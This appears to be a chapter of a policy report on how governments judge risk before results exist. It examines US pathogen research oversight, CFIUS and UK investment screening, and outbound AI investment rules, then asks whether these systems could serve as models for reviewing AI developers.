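The best-known case that the review process may have missed is an NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that studied the risk of coronaviruses passing from bats to people. EcoHealth gave some of its NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China.

NIH did not refer the grant to the review group. Officials told GAO that the newly found bat viruses did not count as potential pandemic pathogens because nobody had shown that they infected people. They also said NIH did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more transmissible or virulent in humans. GAO noted in its later report that studies published in 2013 and 2015 had helped show that certain bat coronaviruses could infect human cells. But the framework's definition required spread through a population, which is much more than infecting cells in a laboratory.

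NIH saw some risk in the SARS-like chimeras, viruses built from parts of different viruses, that EcoHealth described in its second-year progress report. According to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an account by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, NIH managers sent the proposed experiments to an internal committee in 2016 to decide whether they were gain-of-function research. For the third year, NIH required EcoHealth to stop the work if an altered virus grew more than a set amount faster than the original strain. NIH chose growth as a warning sign because it had no data on how harmful or transmissible the new viruses were.

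The condition depended on EcoHealth telling NIH about the growth. *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* is the HHS inspector general's audit of three awards worth about $8.0 million. NIH eventually concluded that a virus had grown enough to meet its benchmark, but it learned of the growth from a progress report that it did not follow up on until nearly two years after the report was due. The inspector general concluded that NIH had missed opportunities to monitor the research and might otherwise have acted sooner.

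EcoHealth maintains that it submitted the report on time and that the experiment did not show enhanced growth. The inspector general found that someone had started the report on NIH's website in July 2019, but found no evidence that EcoHealth had finished uploading it then. The auditors did not assess whether the experiment showed enhanced growth. They relied on NIH's conclusion that EcoHealth should have reported the result immediately.

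The government later suspended EcoHealth from all federal funding while it considered a longer ban, as a U.S. House subcommittee heard in 2024.

The inspector general treated the decision not to refer the grant to the review group as within NIH's discretion, and did not find that NIH had broken the rules. It did recommend that NIH check whether NIAID staff were in fact erring on the side of inclusion. A broader test might well have led to a referral, but nobody knows whether the group would then have refused the experiments.

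GAO's 2026 review found no source that identified any outbreak as definitely the result of gain-of-function research. One of its eight experts believed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that such research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic. Another thought a laboratory accident was possible but also considered other explanations plausible, such as natural spread from wild animals.

NIH's failure to monitor the research is better established than a failure in its review before funding. NIH had identified a risk and set a sensible limit, but for nearly two years it did not notice that it lacked the report it needed to enforce that limit.

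### A replacement that lasted a day

In May 2024 the White House science office, OSTP, published a policy to replace the 2017 framework. The new policy covered many more organisms and experiments and gave researchers' institutions a larger role in identifying risky work. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported, however, that it was narrower than an earlier proposal. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for tighter control, gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer than the old guidance, but he regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

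The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order directing OSTP to revise or replace it within 120 days. On 7 May, NIH withdrew its instructions for the policy in its *Implementation Update* (2025). The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older policies still applied in the meantime.

The 120-day deadline passed in early September 2025, and the replacement appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. Nobody can judge how well the 2024 policy would have worked, because it was never properly tried.

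### Forty suspended projects

The executive order also suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It defined this as work on an infectious agent or toxin that could have significant consequences for society and that seeks or achieves at least one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
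- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

On 18 June 2025, NIH told the institutions it funds to search their projects for gain-of-function research by the end of the month. Its notice, *Implementation Update* (2025), allowed no exceptions for projects that met the definition.

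By late July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for better treatment of tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 that concerned tuberculosis. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had sent the White House a list of 172 more awards that NIH might suspend.

Twelve of the tuberculosis projects fell under the outcome about resistance to treatment. Treatment Action Group argued that most of the suspended studies used common methods to find genes that already help the bacterium survive antibiotics or the immune system, and that some were trying to weaken the bacterium. It added that tuberculosis killed about 1.3 million people in a year, so delaying research on it was also dangerous. The American Society for Microbiology raised similar objections in a letter to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations (ASM, 2025).

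Some of these experiments may still fit the order's wording. A scientist who breeds bacteria that survive a drug, in order to learn how they do it, has made them resistant to treatment. It is harder to judge whether the result could have significant consequences for society when such bacteria already circulate. Several experts warned in May that the order's vague wording could stop fairly safe studies, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

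NIH staff disagreed with the agency's leadership about the list. According to Treatment Action Group, the Washington Post reported that Memoli had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers considered safe. In a statement included in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said it had asked NIAID for every project that might fit the definition, but NIAID's staff "inappropriately" judged which projects did fit and shortened the list. It said Memoli ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, and reviewers would make the final decisions under the new policy.

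Both sides had a reasonable case. NIAID's staff knew the experiments and could spare harmless ones a long delay. But NIAID had funded many of them, and critics had complained about its narrow reading of the rules in the EcoHealth case. Memoli's method was the first stage of a two-stage screen.

The second stage did not exist. NIH confirmed in its notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (28 July 2026) that the projects were still on hold a year later. A pause of a few weeks would have done little harm even if most of the flags were wrong, but a year without funding can end a project.

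The share of false alarms depends on whose judgment one accepts. If NIAID's staff were right about the studies Memoli restored, about a quarter of the roughly 40 suspensions were false alarms. If Treatment Action Group was right about all 22 tuberculosis projects, more than half were. While the experiments are suspended, there are no results to show who was right, just as a lender can't learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

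### The policy of July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the 2017 framework and the 2024 policy, and bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Its seven outcomes are nearly the same as those in the executive order, but extend to making animals or plants more susceptible. The ban applies to work that seeks or achieves one of these outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving it, if the result could do significant harm to society. The policy also covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's usual molecules.

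Every scientist who applies for federal life-science money must now attest in writing whether the project is, or might be, dangerous gain-of-function research. The scientist's institution must certify the answer, and the funding agency must check it. If the project might qualify, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps the scientist assess the risks and benefits and write a plan for avoiding the banned outcomes. A single independent body for the whole government then reviews the plan, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the agency.

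The old group could recommend an experiment that would create an ePPP if the benefits justified the risk, and it did so twice. The new body must instead make sure that a project falls outside the ban, though reviewers should still weigh the project's contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm.

The policy partly fixes the problem GAO found. An experiment "has the potential" for a bad outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", but not if they would consider it possible though highly unlikely. The hypothetical experiment with a 20% chance of producing an ePPP would therefore go to review. But the policy does not define "substantial risk", so it is unclear whether 20% is enough to ban the experiment. Lipsitch was less enthusiastic than in 2024 and thought officials could apply the new policy in ways that "range from too permissive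 to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

A scientist or institution that breaks the rules, for instance by deliberately giving a false negative attestation, can lose federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. This penalty gives scientists a good reason not to lie, and may lead nervous ones to declare harmless projects. However, the prospect of two more reviews discourages them from declaring projects.

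The most useful change for measuring accuracy allows the independent body to audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year, chosen at random. In a negative attestation, a scientist declares that a project needs no special review. Random audits would let the government estimate how many risky projects go without that review, using the method described earlier for cleared cases. But the rule sets no minimum, so the body could audit none. An auditor who reads only the proposal could also miss whatever the scientist failed to foresee.

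#### Research outside the rules

The ban applies only to federally funded work. An institution that takes federal life-science money must also look for dangerous gain-of-function research funded by others and report it once a year. A company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar checks. The government would need a new law to stop all such research, and a group of agencies will consider the options. In 2023, White House officials could not tell GAO how much research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens (ePPP) was privately funded.

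Purely computational work also falls outside the ban, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government considers a security concern. The rules therefore allow a scientist to use software to design a more dangerous virus, but they apply to a proposal to make it. OSTP will convene a group to monitor the overlap of biology and AI. Experts quoted by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health had pointed out both gaps in the 2024 policy.

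#### Progress so far

Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the independent body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* also gives mid-November as the policy's expected start. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees.

ASPR has a heading for reviews under the new policy but lists no reviews under it. It has announced that a federally funded research centre will run the independent body, to protect that independence, and that details will follow. NIH has promised to lift the suspension and start processing the flagged projects once the guidance and the body are in place.

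### How often the reviewers were right

Nobody can calculate the sensitivity or precision of the 2017 framework. The review group considered four projects, asking for changes to two and rejecting parts of the other two. It may have judged all four correctly, or it may have intervened regardless of the risk. We would need to see how it treated a harmless project to tell, and the four may not have included one.

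No one has publicly linked an accident to the two projects that went ahead. But with only two projects, even if each had a 75% chance of an accident, there would be about a 6% chance that neither had one.

The harm that most worries people is also very rare. Suppose one ePPP project in 1,000 would cause a serious outbreak. At the framework's rate of about four projects in seven years, the record of a group that approved every project would look perfect for 1,750 years, on average, before the first such outbreak.

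NIAID's decisions were probably more important, because its committee chose which projects the group would see. A list of the projects the committee considered but did not refer, with its reasons, would let outside experts judge whether any should have been referred, without waiting for an accident.

GAO found in January 2026 that HHS agencies do not publish enough information for the public to count their decisions. They do not publish the outcomes of many risk reviews, the safeguards they required or the total number of higher-risk projects they support, although they already give much of this information to other parts of the government. HHS also did not tell GAO who sat on the 2017 review group, partly because staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in this research.

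Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a dangerous experiment could help somebody repeat it. But totals would reveal very little. The programme that controls access to the most dangerous agents already publishes how many restricted experiments it approves and denies each year. ASPR and CDC officials told GAO that they would support publishing how many pathogen projects agencies reviewed and how many they turned down because of risk. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration, which had turned down none for that reason, said they did not publish such information because nobody required them to.

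GAO recommended that HHS publish and regularly update this information. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, but promised to be open about the scope of the research once the new policy was in place. The 2026 policy requires the independent body to report its recommendations publicly every year, but doesn't require it to publish its audit findings.

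## Screening foreign investment

The group that reviewed risky pathogen research considered four projects in about seven years. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) receives more filings than that in a typical week and publishes yearly counts of how it handled them. Outsiders can therefore learn much more about how CFIUS works, but they still can't tell how often its decisions are right.

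### How CFIUS judges a deal

The Treasury chairs CFIUS, a committee of several government departments. Its officials divide the risk of a deal into three parts. The threat is the buyer's intent and ability to harm national security. The vulnerability is anything about the American business that would let the buyer cause that harm, such as secret technology or soldiers' medical records. The consequence is the damage that would follow if the buyer exploited the vulnerability.

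A serious risk requires a threat, a vulnerability and a harmful consequence. In 2024 the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) received a filing about a foreign purchase in the bakery and tortilla business. Even a hostile owner could probably do little harm with such a business, unless it overlooked a sensitive site such as an air base.

The evidence is mostly inputs, as it would be for an AI developer with no model. CFIUS considers whether a foreign government controls the buyer, whether the buyer has acquired several companies in the same supply chain and whether it has done business in sanctioned countries. It also considers whether the American company supplies the government, holds sensitive data or has few competitors. These facts show what the buyer could do and sometimes what it has done, but officials have to guess what it will do with the American company.

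Most filings are voluntary, but companies must file for some deals involving critical technologies, and for some in which a foreign government has a substantial interest in the buyer. Companies can file either a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses within 30 days, or a full notice, which starts a review of up to 45 days. If CFIUS needs longer, it opens an investigation of up to 45 more days.

If officials still see a risk, they can negotiate a mitigation agreement, a set of binding conditions under which the deal may proceed. The agreement might keep the American company's computer network separate from its new owner's, or require a government-approved security officer. If no conditions would be enough, the companies can withdraw. If they don't, CFIUS can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide and can order a buyer to sell a company it already owns.

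The president needs credible evidence that the buyer "might" take action that threatens national security, and must conclude that other laws are inadequate. This standard of proof is low, as it must be for the government to act before any harm occurs.

A deal that CFIUS clears receives "safe harbor", which means neither the committee nor the president will normally review it again. The main exceptions are for companies that gave false information or seriously broke a mitigation agreement. Investors need this certainty, but it also means CFIUS has few chances to learn which deals it wrongly cleared.

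### What CFIUS did in 2025

CFIUS reported that it handled 347 transactions in 2025, 140 submitted as declarations and 207 as notices. It cleared 92 of the declarations and requested a full notice for 36 others. It investigated 114 of the 207 notices.

Companies withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them, 37 before the end of the year, usually because they wanted more time to consider the conditions CFIUS had proposed. The 207 notices therefore covered at most 170 separate deals, some of which had also begun as declarations. Chinese investors filed the most notices, 33, but investors from Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada had the most separate deals, probably because Chinese investors had to refile more often.

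CFIUS adopted mitigation measures or conditions for 25 notices, or 12%. Only 15 of these notices were for deals it cleared. Most of the others involved temporary protections, or conditions on deals the companies were abandoning.

Companies abandoned seven deals over security, either because CFIUS could find no adequate conditions or because they would not accept the ones it proposed. They abandoned three more for commercial reasons, and the president prohibited two.

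Presidents made only nine decisions on the 2,263 notices that companies filed from 2016 to 2025. That small number understates CFIUS's power, because a company that expects a ban has good reason to withdraw before the president announces one. Most of the deals that CFIUS stopped in 2025 ended without a presidential order.

### The British system

The United Kingdom's National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires a buyer to notify the government before taking a large enough stake in a company in any of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. The law applies to British buyers too. Officials normally have 30 working days to clear a deal or "call it in" for a full assessment. After that assessment, the government can make a final order that imposes conditions on the deal or prohibits it.

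In July, the Cabinet Office published its figures for April 2025 to March 2026. Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* summarises them, and the table compares them with the American figures.

| | United States, 2025 | United Kingdom, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | 347 | 1,324 |
| Closer examination | 114 investigations | 60 call-ins |
| Allowed with conditions | 15 | 8 |
| Prohibited | 2 | 1 |

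HSF Kramer (2026) reported that British officials cleared 95.6% of the acquisitions they reviewed with no further action. CFIUS investigated 55% of its notices. These figures don't show that CFIUS is stricter, because 1,135 of the British notifications were mandatory, while most American companies can choose whether to file. Their lawyers will usually have ruled out the most obviously harmless deals before filing.

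Buyers with British links accounted for five of the nine final orders, and buyers with Chinese links for three. Chinese-linked buyers were involved in 30% of call-ins. A British owner can be a security risk too, for instance if it closes the only factory that makes a part the army needs.

Some companies complete a deal without the required approval and apply for it afterwards. The government received 42 such applications in 2025–26, and two of the nine final orders arose from applications of this kind. Two orders are equivalent to about 5% of the applications received, compared with 0.4% for notified acquisitions. Deals that officials hear about late may therefore be riskier than those reported on time, but the numbers are tiny and an order may concern an application from the year before.

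Officials also found 42 possible offences of completing a deal without approval. They fined nobody but made the companies give assurances about future deals.

Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) reports that the government proposes to narrow the notification rules for AI while extending them for data centres. A rule about AI can cover many ordinary businesses as more of them use it, whereas officials can identify a data centre fairly easily.

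Neither government publishes an error rate. They can't observe what a blocked buyer would have done, and *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (UK Government, 2022) explains that the UK government has no duty to publish anything about an individual deal before making a final order. Little is therefore public about the deals it cleared. Outsiders have to rely on rougher evidence: deals that governments found too late, conditions that companies broke, and decisions that a government later reversed.

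### Deals that nobody reported

In November 2017 ByteDance, a Chinese company, agreed to buy Musical.ly, a video app popular with American teenagers. It did not notify CFIUS, and the following August it merged the app into TikTok. CFIUS opened a review in 2019, when TikTok already had tens of millions of American users. President Trump ordered ByteDance to give up the American business in August 2020, but ByteDance went to court and the government did not enforce the order. In 2024 Congress passed a separate law to force a sale. A joint venture took over TikTok's American operations in January 2026, more than eight years after the purchase.

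CFIUS acted more quickly on Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay men. Beijing Kunlun Tech, a Chinese games company, bought a majority of Grindr in January 2016 and the rest two years later, again without notifying CFIUS. In 2019 the committee told Kunlun to sell Grindr, and in March 2020 Kunlun agreed to sell it for about $600 million, without the president having to issue an order.

Grindr fits the three-part test well. The Chinese government could pressure the app's owner, Kunlun; the app held users' locations, private messages and sometimes their HIV status; and a foreign intelligence service could have used such information to blackmail an American official. But Kunlun had owned the app for more than three years before CFIUS intervened, which gave it plenty of time to copy the data if it had meant to.

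Neither sale proves that the owner misused anything, so neither case counts as a miss if a miss requires proven harm. The weakness was that buyers could decide whether to file, and nobody had asked CFIUS to judge these deals when they closed. Congress made some filings mandatory in 2018, after both purchases.

A more recent case began with a tip from the public. Mondaq's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report* mentions an unreported deal that the president prohibited in 2024. MineOne, a company with Chinese owners, had bought land in Wyoming in 2022 and used it to mine cryptocurrency within a mile of an air force base that operates nuclear missiles. Officials could have recognized the problem from the land's location, but somebody first had to notice the purchase.

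CFIUS now looks for such deals in commercial databases, news reports, intelligence and tips. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases, investigated 90 of them and opened official inquiries into 62. It asked for a filing in nine cases, and companies in two more filed after it contacted them.

CFIUS requested filings for 10% of the 90 deals it investigated. If it had picked those 90 at random from 3,000 deals, outsiders could estimate that about 300 of the 3,000 deserved a filing. But it presumably picked them because they looked worrying, so the share among the other 2,910 is probably much lower. Even 1% of those would be about 29 deals, roughly three times the number for which CFIUS requested filings.

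A small random sample of the deals CFIUS passed over would give a far better estimate. The policy on pathogen research allows random audits of this kind, but CFIUS reports none. A request for a filing also only starts a review, and CFIUS doesn't report how many of the nine deals turned out to be dangerous. The figures would therefore be weak evidence of its accuracy even if it had chosen the 90 at random.

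### Conditions that companies broke

When CFIUS clears a deal with conditions, it predicts that the conditions will control the risk. US Treasury's *CFIUS Enforcement* lists nine fines from 2018 to 2024, eight of them for breaking mitigation terms or orders. Mondaq counts five fines in 2024, one more than the Treasury lists for that year.

T-Mobile received the largest fine, $60 million. In 2018 the company had accepted a national security agreement as part of its merger with Sprint, which left the combined company with foreign owners. CFIUS found that from August 2020 to June 2021, T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and did not promptly report some of the incidents. It concluded that these failures harmed national security.

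The T-Mobile case is the closest thing in the public record to a harmful deal that CFIUS had cleared. But CFIUS had correctly identified sensitive data as a risk and set conditions to address it. If it made a mistake, it was in expecting T-Mobile to obey them. Somebody might also have obtained the data without the merger, since telecommunications companies with no foreign owner have data breaches too.

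Other companies broke their agreements more deliberately. The majority shareholders of one company arranged the removal of all its independent directors, which left nobody to do the security oversight the agreement required. CFIUS fined the company $8.5 million. The parties to another deal failed to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary when the deal closed. They agreed to pay $18 million, and the foreign buyer agreed to give up its interest in the subsidiary. In a much less dramatic breach, a business paid $990,000 for twice failing to keep a statement about its foreign ownership on its website.

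The ninth fine was for lying during a review. A foreign buyer submitted forged documents and signatures and misstated where its money came from. CFIUS discovered this and rejected the filing, and the companies abandoned the deal. The committee deserves credit for catching these forgeries, but nobody knows how many more skillful ones it has missed.

CFIUS issued only two fines from 1975 to 2022. The later increase could reflect worse compliance by companies, but CFIUS has also put far more staff and money into enforcement. Fines can also come years after a breach. T-Mobile's breaches took place in 2020 and 2021, and CFIUS fined it only in 2024. The number of fines in a given period therefore depends heavily on how hard officials look for breaches and how long they take to penalize them.

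#### Who checks the agreements

GAO's *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024) examined how the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) monitors mitigation agreements, which companies sign to address national security risks. CFIUS had about five active agreements at the end of 2000 and almost 230 at the end of 2022. The agreements rarely have an end date, so each new one adds to the monitoring work.

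GAO read 19 agreements in detail, though it did not choose them to be representative. Seventeen required the company to hire people to oversee compliance, and 16 let officials inspect the company's premises and records. Eight required an outside auditor or monitor, whom the company pays, but the government can reject the candidate.

The Defense Department wanted each case officer to handle about 15 agreements, but each was handling about 27. Treasury officials thought they should generally visit a company at least once a year, but for many agreements they visited about once every three years. The agencies had no written process for agreeing on penalties, and officials told GAO that this had delayed action on violations.

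CFIUS made 79 site visits in 2024 and 40 in 2025. It was monitoring 242 agreements and conditions at the end of 2024, and 234 in 2025. At the 2025 rate, it would take nearly six years to make one visit for each agreement. The government shutdown that autumn may explain part of the drop, and some agreements need little checking. For instance, if an agreement only requires a factory to keep making a certain product, officials may be able to check that without a visit.

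The agencies have dealt with some of GAO's criticisms. By mid-2025 they had agreed to consider every two years whether each agreement was still needed, and to meet twice a year about staffing. GAO still listed two of its five recommendations as open, including the one for a written enforcement process. The Treasury had drafted a process, but the other agencies had not agreed to it.

Nobody can calculate a reliable violation rate from this evidence. Treasury officials told GAO that most violations are minor, but that agencies record them differently and may disagree about whether an incident is one violation or several. Officials also handle some violations by letter, without publishing a fine. A company that has received few visits may have a clean record only because nobody has checked it.

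### The U.S. Steel reversal

CFIUS reports that in 2025 it adopted one mitigation agreement after a new review of a deal that a president had prohibited earlier that year. It does not name the companies, but the case it describes matches Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel.

The Japanese company Nippon Steel agreed to buy U.S. Steel in December 2023, and CFIUS received a notice about the deal the following March. Both presidential candidates criticised it during the 2024 campaign. The agencies on the committee could not agree on a recommendation, according to The National Law Review, and referred the decision to President Biden on 23 December 2024. He prohibited the deal on 3 January 2025, saying there was credible evidence that the buyer might threaten national security. The companies sued, arguing that his reasons were political.

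On 7 April President Trump ordered CFIUS to review the deal again and to advise whether the companies' proposed measures would be enough. CFIUS sent its recommendation on 21 May, according to Hunton's *Nippon Steel Completes Acquisition of US Steel Under National Security Agreement*. On 13 June the president allowed the deal provided the companies signed a national security agreement, and they completed it within days. Nippon Steel promised about $11 billion of investment by 2028 and gave the American government a "golden share", which lets it veto certain decisions, such as moving US Steel's headquarters abroad.

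Biden prohibited the deal on one set of terms and Trump allowed it on another, so both could have been right. If the main danger was that a foreign owner might close American steelworks, a government veto could reduce that danger enough to change the decision. The reversal therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the first decision was a false alarm.

The two presidents may also have weighed the same facts differently. National security has no fixed measure, and one president may worry more about steel supplies, another about losing investment from an ally. Or the second decision may have been the mistake. A reversal shows that at least one thing changed, which could be the terms, the evidence or the person deciding.

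The law allows for such changes. The White House's June order, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel*, quotes the statute's provision that a president may block a deal "for such time as the President considers appropriate", so a prohibition under it needn't be permanent.

Later events will not easily show whether the risk was judged correctly, because the agreement now affects how Nippon Steel behaves. It is also unclear whose judgment they would test, since CFIUS was divided and a president made each decision.

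### What screening costs

False alarms do damage if they drive away harmless buyers. Researchers measured the effect of a 2007 law that gave CFIUS much stronger powers. The committee had treated 61 industries as critical to national security, and these contain about a third of American public companies. Using data from 1990 to 2016, the researchers compared foreign takeovers of companies in those industries with foreign takeovers of other companies, before and after the law.

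This design, called difference-in-differences, removes changes that affected both groups equally, such as a recession. After the law, the chance of a foreign takeover fell by about half a percentage point more among the security-related companies than among the others. That is a large drop, because the overall chance in the sample was only 2.1%. The drop was largest among companies that did a lot of research.

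The researchers also checked whether something else had caused the fall in foreign takeovers. Takeovers by American buyers, which CFIUS does not review, did not change, and neither did foreign purchases of stakes worth less than $100 million, which seldom give the buyer much control. The two groups had followed similar paths before the law. These results are good evidence that tougher screening reduced foreign takeovers, though some other change that affected only large foreign purchases in those industries could still have contributed.

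The study can't show how many of the missing deals would have been harmful. The law could have caused the half-point drop by scaring off spies or by scaring off honest investors. The drop was concentrated among research-heavy companies, which fits either explanation, because those companies have technology a hostile buyer would want and also stand to gain a lot from foreign money.

Screening probably burdens honest buyers mostly through delay and uncertainty. Before the 2007 law, CFIUS approved 98% of reviewed deals without an investigation. In 2025 it investigated more than half of its notices, and those cases took 83 days on average. That figure excludes days when government shutdowns paused the review period, and a company that withdraws and refiles starts again. In the British cases that ended in a final order, the median time from notification to order was 122 working days (nearly six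 months), which may be longer than a seller in financial trouble can wait.

In 2025 the Treasury began a pilot programme to reduce the burden on foreign investors it already knows. The programme collects detailed information from some of them before they have a deal to file. This might speed up harmless cases, provided an investor with a clean record doesn't later change its behaviour or owners.

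### When investors must judge a Chinese AI company

CFIUS screens foreign investment in the United States. Since 2 January 2025, a separate Treasury rule has restricted American investment in Chinese companies, including those in Hong Kong and Macau, that work on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI. American investors must decide for themselves whether a deal is banned, reportable or unrestricted, because the government does not review each deal in advance. They face penalties if they get it wrong.

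For AI, the answer depends partly on training compute:

| Compute used to train the AI system | What an American investor must do |
|---|---|
| More than 10^23 FLOP | Notify the Treasury |
| More than 10^24 FLOP, mainly on biological sequence data | Not invest |
| More than 10^25 FLOP | Not invest |

The limit for biological sequence data is ten times lower because such data includes the genetic code of viruses. The rule also covers certain uses regardless of compute. For example, it bans investment in companies developing AI exclusively for military purposes, and requires notification for some systems intended for cybersecurity or the control of robots. It exempts some investments, including most purchases of publicly traded shares.

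Under the rule, an investor "knows" a fact if it actually knows it or is aware of a high probability that the fact is true or will become true. It also counts as knowing what it had reason to know, meaning what a reasonable and diligent inquiry would have revealed. The Treasury will consider whether the investor questioned the company, sought contractual assurances, checked public sources and followed up warning signs. Deliberately avoiding the question is therefore no defence, but an honest investor who asked properly and was deceived should be safe.

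An investor sometimes has to predict what a company will do. For example, an investor entering a joint venture with a Chinese partner must consider whether the venture will start developing AI that the rule covers. An investor that learns after a deal that the rule should have applied must notify the Treasury within 30 days of finding out.

DeepSeek in May 2023 shows how hard the judgment could be, although the rule did not yet exist. A 90-day run on its parent's chips could have reached roughly 10^25 FLOP, the level of the ban, so a small difference in the efficiency an investor assumed would have decided whether the ban seemed to apply. The notification level would have been far easier to judge, because even a 30-day run at 10% of full speed would have used about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times that level.

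The investor would also have needed to know that DeepSeek planned to use its chips for one large run, and would probably have had to rely on the company's word. A founder who wants American money has a reason to give a low estimate of the run's size. But the rule would not have affected DeepSeek at that stage, because its parent was paying for everything.

The rule produces even less evidence about its accuracy than CFIUS does. Investors notify the Treasury only of deals they go ahead with and believe they must report. They don't report harmless deals they turned down out of caution, or deals they wrongly judged free of restrictions, so the Treasury may never learn of these mistakes.

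Congress gave the restrictions a firmer legal basis in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), which became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. The Act extends them to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under the Maduro government, and adds hypersonic systems and high-performance computing to the technologies they cover. It gives the Treasury 450 days, until mid-March 2027, to issue new regulations, and the 2025 rule stays in force until they replace it.

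Two parts of the Act would make the investor's task easier. The Treasury is to set up a way for investors to ask in confidence whether a planned deal is covered, although its answer will not be binding. It may also publish a list of companies it considers covered, but a company missing from the list could still be covered.

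## Whether these two systems are good models for AI developers

People who want early review of AI developers can point out that governments already review pathogen experiments and foreign investments before anyone knows how they will turn out. The argument runs as follows:

1. Governments already judge projects before results exist.
2. Those judgments are good enough to justify their cost.
3. AI developers resemble the projects that governments judge.
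4. So governments should review AI developers in a similar way.

### Judging before results exist

The first premise is true, and it also holds for other systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how developers use their own unreleased models, gives more American examples. A laboratory must register with the health department before possessing the Ebola virus. A manufacturer needs a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to test a new pesticide. A manufacturer that wants to try out a new chemical with a few customers must persuade the EPA that the trial poses no unreasonable risk, and must state the maximum number of people it will supply.

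Pesticide regulators and CFIUS seldom have to judge an organisation that has produced nothing. A pesticide company submits earlier toxicity results, and CFIUS generally reviews a business that is already trading. The two systems are therefore better models for reviewing an established AI developer before its next training run than for reviewing a start-up in its first month.

### Whether the judgments are good enough

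Nobody has shown that the second premise is true, because neither system publishes an error rate. Some drawbacks are easier to see, such as the tuberculosis projects that lost a year of funding and the fall in foreign takeovers after Congress strengthened CFIUS. CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* also reports a growing perception that the committee's reviews are inefficient and inconsistent.

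The best evidence for the premise comes from the Federal Select Agent Program, which registers laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) studied the program as a model for AI regulation and concluded that it had probably reduced risk. From 2014 to 2021, officials received 113 requests for experiments that might need special approval. Twenty needed it, and officials refused 8 of those. From 2003 to 2016, officials suspended or revoked the registrations of 10 organisations, when about 300 were registered.

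The refusals don't show that officials said no to the right experiments. The suspensions are better evidence because they followed serious violations of the rules. But in those cases officials were judging how a laboratory had behaved, which is much easier than predicting what an experiment will produce.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya also interviewed three former officials from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who all thought registration worked. People who have run a programme may well overrate it, though one of them now worked at a laboratory it inspects. She said one of her researchers faced a year's wait to register.

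Early review might be worth its cost even if reviewers are wrong most of the time. If a review costs a developer $20 million in delay and a disaster would cost the world $100 billion, the review pays for itself if it lowers the chance of disaster by 1 in 5,000. But this calculation is a better argument for keeping early review cheap than for trusting its verdicts, because nobody could measure such a small reduction among a few dozen developers, and anyone could justify almost any review by assuming a $10 trillion disaster.

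### How closely AI developers resemble the projects

The table compares the two systems with the position of an AI developer whose investors are all private and American. The last column excludes laws written specifically for AI.

| Feature | Pathogen research | CFIUS | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials judge | One experiment | One deal | A whole organisation and any model it might train |
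| What starts the review | A request for federal money | A filing, or the discovery of an unreported deal | Nothing in either system |
| Who supplies the facts | The scientist and the scientist's institution | The companies, plus intelligence and public records | Mainly the developer, though its cloud provider could confirm some of them |
| Leverage | Refusing or withdrawing money | Imposing conditions or blocking the deal | No grant to refuse and no foreign deal to block |
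| Checks on later conduct | Progress reports and audits | Site visits, outside monitors and fines | Only those the developer agrees to |

Two of these differences, in what officials judge and in their leverage, are serious problems for the third premise.

#### One experiment or every ability

A scientist who applies to study how H7N9 bird flu could become airborne tells reviewers which organism and trait to worry about, but a developer planning a general model can say only that it should be better than the last one at most things. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that generative AI is a poor target for regulation because its models are general and easy for people to adapt.

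The pathogen reviewers' test, whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", is hard to apply to a training run. Suppose reviewers list 20 dangerous capabilities and estimate that the planned model has a 5% chance of acquiring each. They would not reasonably anticipate any one of them. But if the chances were independent, the model would have a 64% chance of acquiring at least one. Capabilities tend to rise together, so the true figure would be lower, possibly close to 5%. The reviewers could flag nearly every large run or none, depending on how they interpret the test.

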